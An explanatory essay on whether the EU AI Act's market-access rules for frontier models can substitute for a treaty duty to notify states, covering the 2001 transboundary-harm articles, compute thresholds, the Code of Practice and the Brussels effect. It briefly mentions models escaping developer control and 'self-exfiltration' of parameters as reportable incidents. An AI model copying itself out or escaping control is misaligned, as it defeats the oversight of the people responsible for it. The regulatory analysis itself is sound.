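# Can the EU's market-access rules for frontier AI replace an international duty to notify other states?

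## What a duty to notify other states requires, and how a market-access rule differs

An AI model that a company trains in one country can harm people in many others. Someone abroad may use it to break into a hospital's computers or design a pathogen, or the model may act in ways that its developer did not intend and cannot stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control among the dangers of advanced AI, and points out that no jurisdiction can contain such harms within its borders. People in other countries have no say in whether the model is built. Their governments may learn of it only when the company announces it or something goes wrong, because no treaty obliges the country where it is trained to warn them.

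Scholefield and colleagues note that many international rules on AI rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas name two 2024 instruments as the first binding ones, the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI Act sets conditions for supplying AI in Europe, whereas a duty to notify is a promise between governments to warn each other. Whether the Act can replace that duty depends on what a proper warning would involve, which international lawyers have worked out in some detail for dams, smelters and chemical plants.

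### The 2001 articles on transboundary harm

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, set out the general model in its Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. The articles centre on a notification duty, which is a state's obligation to tell other states, before a hazardous activity goes ahead, that the activity may harm them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, had already based a duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity".

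The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country. The state of origin is the state on whose territory, or under whose control, the activity takes place. An affected state is one whose people or territory the activity may harm, and it need not share a border with the state of origin. If two states could both claim jurisdiction, the state of origin is the one where the activity takes place. On this reading, if an American developer trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the Gulf state would have the duty to notify. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that developing countries raised a similar concern during the drafting, that a host government may not know what a foreign company knows about its own plant. Pemmaraju says they had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India,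 at a plant that the American company Union Carbide controlled.

The Commission decided which risks count by combining the probability of harm with its magnitude. A high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disastrous harm both qualify, but a very low chance of harm that is significant but not disastrous does not. "Significant" means more than detectable, but need not mean "serious" or "substantial". Including unlikely disasters suits AI rather well, because experts disagree most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

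The state of origin must first require prior authorisation for any activity the articles cover, including a private company's, and for any major change to that activity. Before granting authorisation, the state needs an assessment of the harm the activity could cause in other countries. The operator normally carries out the assessment, but the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate the result and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

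If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify the affected states in good time and give them the assessment and the technical information behind it. The International Law Commission meant this information to include both the raw data and the analysis the state relied on. The state of origin must then wait up to six months for a reply before making its decision. Affected states therefore learn of the risk before the decision is made, with enough information to reach their own conclusions.

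Any of the states may then ask for consultations. They agree on a timetable and look for measures that would prevent the harm or reduce the risk, weighing factors such as the benefits of the activity to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, and whether the operator could do the work elsewhere or by other means. If they fail to agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. The Commission deliberately gave the other states no veto. The activities are lawful and often important to the economy of the state of origin, and the tribunal in the Lake Lanoux dispute between France and Spain had observed in 1957 that a state might act in bad faith to paralyse negotiations.

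If a state receives no notice but has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, it may ask the state of origin to look again, and it must document its reasons. If the state of origin refuses, it must document its reasons too, and the suspicious state can then insist on consultations. During consultations, the suspicious state can ask the state of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This safeguard is workable for a reservoir or a smelter, because neighbours can see construction and measure fumes. It would be much less useful for a model that a company is training in private, because a foreign government may have no evidence to document.

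The duty continues after the permit is granted. While the activity runs, the states concerned must exchange any information relevant to preventing harm, and they may need to continue after it ends, as with nuclear waste. The Commission suggested that information concerning many states could pass through an international organisation. The state of origin must also draw up contingency plans, and in an emergency it must notify affected states "without delay" and by the fastest means it has. States must inform the people at risk and ask for their views.

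The state of origin may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would expose industrial secrets or intellectual property. This exception could remove much of the duty in the case of AI, because a government with a leading AI developer in its territory could use it to withhold training methods, details of a model's hacking abilities, and perhaps the model's existence. The Commission called the exception narrow and said that a state that withholds information must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm.

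### How far the articles bind, and whether they fit AI

The articles are still legally a draft. The Commission wrote them in the form of a framework convention, but the UN General Assembly considered them every three years from 2010 to 2022 without turning them into one. In its latest resolution, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly commended them to governments "without prejudice to any future action", invited more comments on what form they should take, and put the subject on the agenda of its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

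The articles still have some legal force. Pemmaraju regards their main components as customary law, which binds states without a treaty: the duty of due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the duty to inform and consult. Pemmaraju saw the articles through to completion as the Commission's special rapporteur and is not a neutral judge of their success, but the courts have backed much of the claim. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, the ICJ found that Uruguay broke its procedural obligations by authorising mills on a shared river without first informing Argentina. However, those obligations came from a 1975 treaty between the two countries, and because the Court found no breach of the substantive rules, Argentina received only a declaration. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental effects of a road along the San Juan River before building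 it. It also held that Nicaragua had no duty to notify anyone about its dredging of the same river, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm.

The duty to notify is real, but it depends on an assessment that the state of origin controls, and a state that skips the procedure may face only minor consequences in court as long as no harm follows.

A harder problem for AI is that the articles apply only to harm caused through the "physical consequences" of an activity. The International Law Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, and explained that the harm must follow from the activity's own physical nature, without a policy decision in between. Its example is a stockpile of weapons, where the articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes but not the risk that a government uses the weapons in a war. AI is hard to classify under this test. A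 model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen resembles a weapon that somebody chooses to use, although the Commission was thinking of choices made by governments rather than criminals. A model that escapes its developer's control and shuts down a power grid is more like the exploding stockpile, but a lawyer for the state of origin could still argue that software has no physical consequences of the required kind.

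Pemmaraju thinks that states could gradually extend the duties to newer concerns such as cyberattacks, but insists that risks unrelated to physical consequences need separate treatment. Pemmaraju also placed climate change outside the articles, because nobody can trace the harm to a single source. Two years later, the ICJ held in its advisory opinion on climate change that custom obliges states "to use all means at their disposal" to prevent activities within their jurisdiction from significantly harming the climate system, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) explains that a duty to cooperate, including by sharing information, also binds all states, whatever treaties they have joined. Custom can evidently grow beyond the 2001 text. Applying it to software would take a further step, and for now the articles are more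 useful for AI as a template than as law in force.

### Conditions for entering a market

A market-access rule is a condition that a company must meet to sell or supply in a jurisdiction, wherever the company is based. It rests on the regulator's authority over its own territory. The EU decides what may enter the European market and on what terms. Those terms may concern what a firm did in California, but the EU does not claim to govern how the firm runs its laboratory there.

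Joanne Scott calls this technique "territorial extension" in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). A link with EU territory triggers the rule, and the regulator then considers conduct abroad when applying it. Scott contrasts this with extraterritorial law, which imposes duties on people who have no such link. But Scott's *The new EU “extraterritoriality”* (2014) describes newer EU laws, notably in financial regulation, that apply to conduct abroad on grounds neither clearly territorial nor clearly extraterritorial. Scott leaves open whether these laws respect the usual limits on jurisdiction.

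Cedric Ryngaert (2014) criticises even the older technique. *Whither Territoriality* describes the EU's reliance on territory as nominal, and its subtitle refers to "norms with universal effects". The criticism has some force, because a company that depends on its European customers probably experiences a condition of entry much like a command. Scott replies, in effect, that the EU does more than export its own norms. In Scott's account, it practises "contingent unilateralism", acting alone on cross-border problems to prompt other countries, or the world as a whole, to deal with them.

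The AI Act applies the technique to AI models, and its reach depends on a few definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A Californian company that offers its model free to users in Paris is therefore a provider, even if it has no office in Europe.

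The Act's heaviest duties for these models concern systemic risk. This means large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including compliance with these duties.

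The 2001 articles require a government to warn other governments of a danger that starts on its territory, whereas the AI Act requires a company to give a regulator information because it wants to supply that regulator's market. Neither the American government nor the Kenyan one, for example, is a party to that exchange. Much of the method's appeal comes from not involving other governments, since the EU could adopt the Act without waiting for the United States or China to sign an agreement.

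### Six questions for comparing them

A scheme can do well in one respect and badly in another. For example, a regulator may receive excellent information too late to use it, or a government may receive an early warning but have no power to act on it. The six questions below therefore treat these matters separately, with answers taken from the 2001 articles.

| Question | Answer under the 2001 articles |
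|---|---|
| Who must tell? | The state of origin, even when a private company runs the activity |
| Who is told? | Every state that the activity is likely to affect, and the people at risk |
| When? | Before the state of origin authorises the activity, with up to six months for a reply; then for as long as the activity runs; immediately in an emergency |
| What is told? | The risk, the assessment and the technical information behind it, except for vital security information, industrial secrets and intellectual property |
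| What may the recipient do with it? | Reach its own view, reply, insist on consultations and warn its own public; it has no veto |
| Whose harm counts? | Harm to people, property or the environment in any state other than the state of origin, near or far |

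## What the EU AI Act makes providers of frontier models disclose

Suppose a company in California plans to train a large language model and sell it worldwide, including in Europe. The model will have 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and will learn from 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The AI Act requires the company to notify the European Commission about the model, but the first notification contains very little, and most of the detail comes around the day of release.

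### Which companies and models the Act covers

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers the company even though it is based in California. The article also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice before training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways a developer brings a model to market: through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software call it, or as a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app. A developer that sells only outside Europe can still become the provider if a customer builds the model into a product for the EU, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use there. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Court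 of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act and the guidelines sort models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program or weather model trained with ten times that much compute would still not qualify, because it can do only one kind of task. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and chose it largely because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

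The Act places heavier duties on providers of models that carry systemic risk. Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, and the European Commission can change this threshold as technology changes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. In its published answers to companies, the Commission explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so it could designate a small model that works as a capable agent.

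### When the two weeks begin

For a large "dense" language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission accepts a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six reflects how training works. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The Californian model therefore needs

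6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is nearly twice the threshold. It crosses the line after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 200 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹² tokens,

or 8.3 trillion, a little over half-way through the run.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters because a training run can end less than two weeks after the model crosses the threshold. The Commission's other method of estimating compute multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the company achieves. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips together perform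 about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the run lasts 21 days, the model crosses the threshold on the twelfth. If the two weeks started only then, the notice would be due four or five days after the run had ended.

With the second trigger, the company must give notice as soon as it knows that the run will exceed the threshold. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, providers can know this "before the training is completed" because training takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources. The European Commission's guidelines go further, saying that providers should estimate their compute before they start the large pre-training run (the main run, which builds the model's general abilities), since the planning comes before it. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they should notify within two weeks.

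If the company finishes its estimate on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, the notice is due by 15 March. But if it finishes the estimate on 31 March, the deadline is 14 April, by which time the chips in the example will have done nearly two thirds of the work. The requirement to notify "without delay" ought to prevent the company from waiting that long, though its lawyers could argue over how much delay the two-week limit allows.

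They could also argue that the Act itself doesn't specify when a provider must make the estimate, and that the recital refers to knowing before training ends, not before it begins. The Commission probably has the better case, because the run in the example uses about ten million chip-hours, and nobody reserves that much computing without having worked out the total.

Even a prompt notice does not delay training, because the AI Act has no counterpart to the six-month wait in the 2001 articles on transboundary harm. The Californian company may start training on the day it sends the notice.

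The Commission asks providers for a compute estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, which gives companies near the threshold some room for error. A figure of 1.8 × 10²⁵ stays above the threshold even if the true number is 30% lower. Had the company planned to use only 8 trillion tokens, its estimate would have been 9.6 × 10²⁴ and it would have owed no notice, although the true figure could have been as high as 1.25 × 10²⁵. A provider in that position must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, and notify if the total will cross the threshold.

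Providers must include later fine-tuning in the total, as well as the main run. They must also include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, even data they throw away, unless that data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so the smaller run would cross the threshold if the company also generated a little over a trillion tokens of synthetic text with a model of the same size.

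When providers count a model's compute against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, they may leave out compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments, and for training a "parent" model for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This last exclusion looks like a weakness, because a company could distil a very capable model into a smaller one whose own compute stays below the threshold, and then release only the smaller one. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk if it found out how capable the model was.

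### A short notice, and a longer one for companies that object

In the notice, the Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the company arrived at it. The company does not have to say what the model may be able to do, what could go wrong or what safeguards it plans. A government that received such a notice under the 2001 articles would rightly complain that it contained no assessment. A developer that has not begun training cannot say much with confidence about a model's abilities, but it usually has forecasts of them.

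The Commission sees those forecasts if the provider contests the classification. Article 52 allows a provider to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The guidelines then call for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advise the provider to add the architecture, training techniques, data handling, expected tool use and anything else relevant to capability. A provider that accepts the classification can therefore tell the Commission much less at this stage than one that contests it.

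The company in the example, whose model is at 1.8 times the compute threshold, might object successfully if its rivals' models were well ahead of its own. The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission's position is that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

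If the company does not notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model itself and may fine the company. But it must first learn of the model some other way, just as a government must first suspect an activity before it can ask about it under the 2001 articles.

### Documents, a representative and incident reports

Article 53 requires providers to document their models, including how they trained and tested them and what the evaluations showed. They must give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities only "upon request" (European Commission, *Article 53*). Providers must also give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation or inform firms that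 build on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk.

A company that modifies another firm's model may take on duties of its own. The European Commission treats the company as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the Californian model, that threshold is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company that exceeded it would have to send its own notice. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications came near this level.

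Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before its model reaches the European market. The AI Office can address this representative instead of the company. If the representative has reason to think that the company is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This duty could alert the Commission to breaches, but the company chooses and pays its representative and may not tell it much.

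Article 55 contains the duties that matter most for safety. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission says these duties begin when the large pre-training run starts, and it expects the provider to keep assessing the model for as long as people use it. But of all this work, only the incident reports routinely go to the AI Office.

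The Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), not for the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidelines apply the same list to models, including harm that a model causes indirectly. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. This addition is valuable because an escaped model might cause no harm for weeks, and under the original definition the developer could have waited until it did before reporting the escape.

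The Act's text alone would give the Commission one number and an explanation before training, and reports of accidents afterwards. The Commission would have to request anything else. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training and expects developers of systemic-risk models to report without being asked, but a separate document sets out the details of that reporting.

### What the Code of Practice adds

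Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary and explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to producing two documents that the Act does not name.

The first is a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk across its models. The company defines tiers of risk, states what level it considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards it will need when a model reaches each tier. It must also estimate when its models will reach a higher tier, explain who in the company is responsible, and disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control;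 cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days. If the Californian company gives notice on 15 March, its framework is due by 12 April, while the model is still in training. An established developer will already have a framework, but for a newcomer this is the Commission's first chance to read about risk as well as compute.

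The second document, the Model Report, covers a single model. The company describes the model's design, abilities and tendencies, how it trained the model and how it expects people to use it. It reports which risks it identified, how it tested for them and what it found, and includes sample inputs and outputs from the tests so that the AI Office can form its own impression. It must list its safeguards and security measures, and attach available reports from independent evaluators or justify having used none. Most usefully, it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much margin for error it has allowed, and what would overturn that conclusion.

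This comes close to the assessment that a state of origin would owe its neighbours under the 2001 articles, but the timing differs. The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days more if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office may therefore receive the full analysis three weeks after Europeans have begun to use the model. The Code does not make release depend on the AI Office reading the report or agreeing with it.

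Signatories must update the report when they have grounds to think its reasoning no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new abilities or an incident has exposed a weakness. They must generally update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

The Code also replaces the Act's general call for prompt incident reports with fixed deadlines. Each runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

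| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Until the company resolves the incident, it must report again at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Although two days is fast for a corporate legal department, it is slow if a model is spreading through hospital networks. When the deadline starts to run may matter more than its length, because a developer can see what happens on its own servers but may never learn that a criminal used a downloaded copy of its model to shut down a power station.

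### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's August 2025 list of the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, written for the start of enforcement in August 2026, says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are applying the Code, but does not name them.

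A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 53 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", unless it follows a European harmonised standard. According to the European Commission, the company must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less about what the company does. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefit of signing for the chapters it left out.

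A company that rejects the Code still has to measure itself against it. But a non-signatory has not promised to deliver a Model Report by the day of release or to report a disrupted power grid within two days. Article 55 requires it to report "without undue delay", and the Commission would have to show that a delay was undue. The lack of a fixed deadline makes early warning less reliable for the developers that have cooperated least.

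Signing the Code of Practice does not prove that a provider complies with the Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may treat them as a reason to reduce a fine. Only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider meets the Act's requirements, and the Code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

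The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission expected companies that were training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 for later release to notify it within two weeks, so its knowledge of models in development should date from that month.

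Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. The AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office first consults the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, and may then seek access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The 2001 articles do not give an affected state a comparable right to send its own engineers to inspect the dam.

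Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk only if a prior evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it may request that a model be restricted or withdrawn without such an evaluation, wherever the step is "necessary and appropriate". The ai-act-law.eu page *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with a requested measure among the grounds for a fine, along with breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving incorrect or misleading answers, and refusing access to a model.

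According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million, which would hurt but might not outweigh the benefit of releasing a leading model a few months early. The developer would probably worry more about losing the European market altogether.

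The Commission intends to begin with technical dialogues with companies rather than fines, and on its enforcement page it calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting access or measures, and the Commission can turn safeguards the provider offers during that dialogue into binding commitments. Dialogue probably gets the AI Office more candid information than a formal demand would, since engineers explain things more freely when lawyers are not monitoring what they admit. It also takes time, during which the model stays on sale.

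Firms that build products on a model are another source of information. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission invites them to report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These firms see how a model behaves in use, but they depend on its developer for their business.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the public argument concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the amendments postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not alter Articles 51 to 55, 91 to 93 or 101, or delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Californian company still faces the same threshold, two-week deadline and maximum fine.

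Under the original Act, the Commission could give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The Omnibus weakened the Commission's position by removing that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission can therefore no longer extend the Model Report and the incident deadlines to companies such as Meta by approving the Code.

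Another change has given the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these systems, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. These powers concern the product, not the model, but the two are hard to separate, because an inspector who asks why a chatbot misbehaved will soon be asking about the model behind it. The premises must be in the EU, however, so the AI Office can enter a Californian company's sales office in Dublin but not the laboratory in California where the company trains and tests its models.

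The Omnibus also says that the AI Office must have adequate resources to enforce the Act, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the EU's annual budget negotiations will decide how many people the Office can employ to read the Model Reports.

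## The view that access to the EU market can do the work of a treaty

Governments have had a quarter of a century to turn the 2001 articles on transboundary harm into a treaty and have not done so. The EU took a little over four years to go from the first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, to binding duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Supporters of the market-access route start from this contrast. They argue that if a large market can change what companies do everywhere, the world can have most of the benefits of a notification treaty without waiting for one.

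This view rests on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies apply them worldwide or other states copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the effect, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its standards without using international institutions or asking other nations to cooperate, and that other states can do little to stop it. She was writing about antitrust, privacy, health and environmental rules. The argument that market access can replace warnings between governments extends her theory, and it depends first on whether frontier models are the kind of product to which the theory applies.

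### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021) set out five conditions for the Brussels effect in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*. A jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the regulatory capacity to make and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to "inelastic" targets, people or firms that cannot easily move out of reach. Production must be non-divisible, meaning that companies find it impossible or unprofitable to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

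*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022) is the main early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. The report predates ChatGPT and the Act's final rules on general-purpose models, but much of its reasoning still applies.

Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at at least 15%. One industry estimate for 2021 had Europe, including some countries outside the EU, spending about $17 billion of a global $85 billion, or 20%. The European Commission's own method gave 22%, and the EU's share of world output gave 15%. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to the market for frontier models. Still, training a frontier model costs a great deal and serving each additional customer costs comparatively little, so a developer that has already paid for training has a strong reason to sell in a market of this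 size. The Act also applies the same rules in all 27 member states, which makes them one large market in practice.

Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung looked at the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. But the Irish regulator, which handles many of the largest American firms because their European headquarters are in Ireland, was notoriously slow, and a civil liberties group found that 98% of the major cases referred to it remained unresolved. The final AI Act avoids this bottleneck by making the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A supporter of the market-access view can add that the AI Office has few companies to oversee, whereas the GDPR covers almost every business that holds customer data.

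For this argument to hold, EU rules need to be stricter than other countries' rules only in some respects. Bradford attributes the EU's appetite for strict rules partly to its history of building a single market through common regulation, and partly to a greater willingness to act before the evidence of harm is complete. That willingness suits dangers that nobody has yet observed. The argument is about market access, and the EU is the jurisdiction that now meets its conditions. If the United States or China adopted stricter rules, companies would, on this theory, follow those instead, provided the market was large and open enough.

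Inelasticity seems to hold fairly well. Bradford contrasts capital, which can move when regulation is burdensome, with consumers, who mostly stay where they are. A developer therefore cannot escape the AI Act by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. Business customers are more mobile, and Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a hedge fund that moves its assets to avoid a costly rule. But few companies would move an office abroad to use a different language model.

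### Why a company might build only one version

Bradford's theory depends most on non-divisibility, because without it a company could follow EU rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere. Bradford describes several kinds. Some are legal, as with mergers. Two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another, so one regulator's objection affects the whole deal. Others are technical or economic, as when a company could make two versions of a product but would lose the savings from making one. Reputation matters too. A developer that had told the AI Office that its model needed a safeguard against helping to make pathogens would have trouble explaining to Indian customers why it had removed the safeguard for them.

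Siegmann and Anderljung turn the economic part into a comparison of profits. Leaving out some smaller costs, a company that already sells a compliant product in the EU will sell it elsewhere too if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

All the terms concern business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version and V₁ the running cost of compliance. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that second version, and D is the extra cost of developing and maintaining two products instead of one. The fixed cost of complying with EU law doesn't appear, because the company has already paid it.

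Suppose a developer could earn €10 billion outside Europe with a version that lacks the EU safeguards. Including the safeguards would drive away customers worth €200 million and cost €50 million to run, and other countries impose no costs of their own. The compliant version would then bring in €9.75 billion, so the developer will sell it everywhere if a second version would cost more than €250 million. It will sell one version if a second would require a separate training run costing €1 billion, but two if a €5 million filter can confine the safeguards to Europe.

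Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive case "early forking", in which the two versions must diverge early in development, for example at the choice of training data. Late forking is much cheaper. Tesla, for instance, used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Whether a frontier model must fork early or late depends on the safeguard. Removing dangerous biology from the training data is an early fork, while blocking certain answers for users with European internet addresses is a late one.

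Developers can hardly comply with several of the Act's duties for Europe alone. Testing a model for hacking ability shows what the model can do wherever it is used. Protecting the parameters of the copy that serves Europe from theft would be pointless if another copy sat unprotected in Texas. The same applies to efforts to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. These duties address some of the dangers that most need international attention, so the case for the market-access view is stronger for frontier models than for many of the products Bradford wrote about.

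### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung, following Bradford, distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules in countries that do not require them, from a de jure effect, in which other states adopt rules influenced by the EU's. They thought both effects were likely for parts of the draft Act. The draft mainly regulated AI systems by their use and put the strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses, an estimated 5–15% of the EU market.

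| Part of the 2021 draft | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery and other goods already under EU safety law | Likely | Makers of medical devices tend to sell one product worldwide |
| AI for hiring, firing and assigning work | Plausibly | Whether customers see compliance as a sign of quality |
| General AI systems and foundation models | Likely for some | Whether the Act would cover them, and whether compliance would require early forking |
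| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | Likely for some | Cheap to do everywhere, but also cheap to limit to Europe |
| Credit scoring, policing and border control | Unlikely | Governments and regional firms dominate these markets |
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | Unlikely | The bans apply mainly to governments |

Of the requirements for high-risk systems, Siegmann and Anderljung expected those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be the most likely to spread beyond the EU. Several of these resemble the final Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. But when they wrote, the Commission's proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, and the member states were still debating a French compromise that would have added some. The final Act covers these models, but with duties about large-scale dangers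 that Siegmann and Anderljung could not have assessed.

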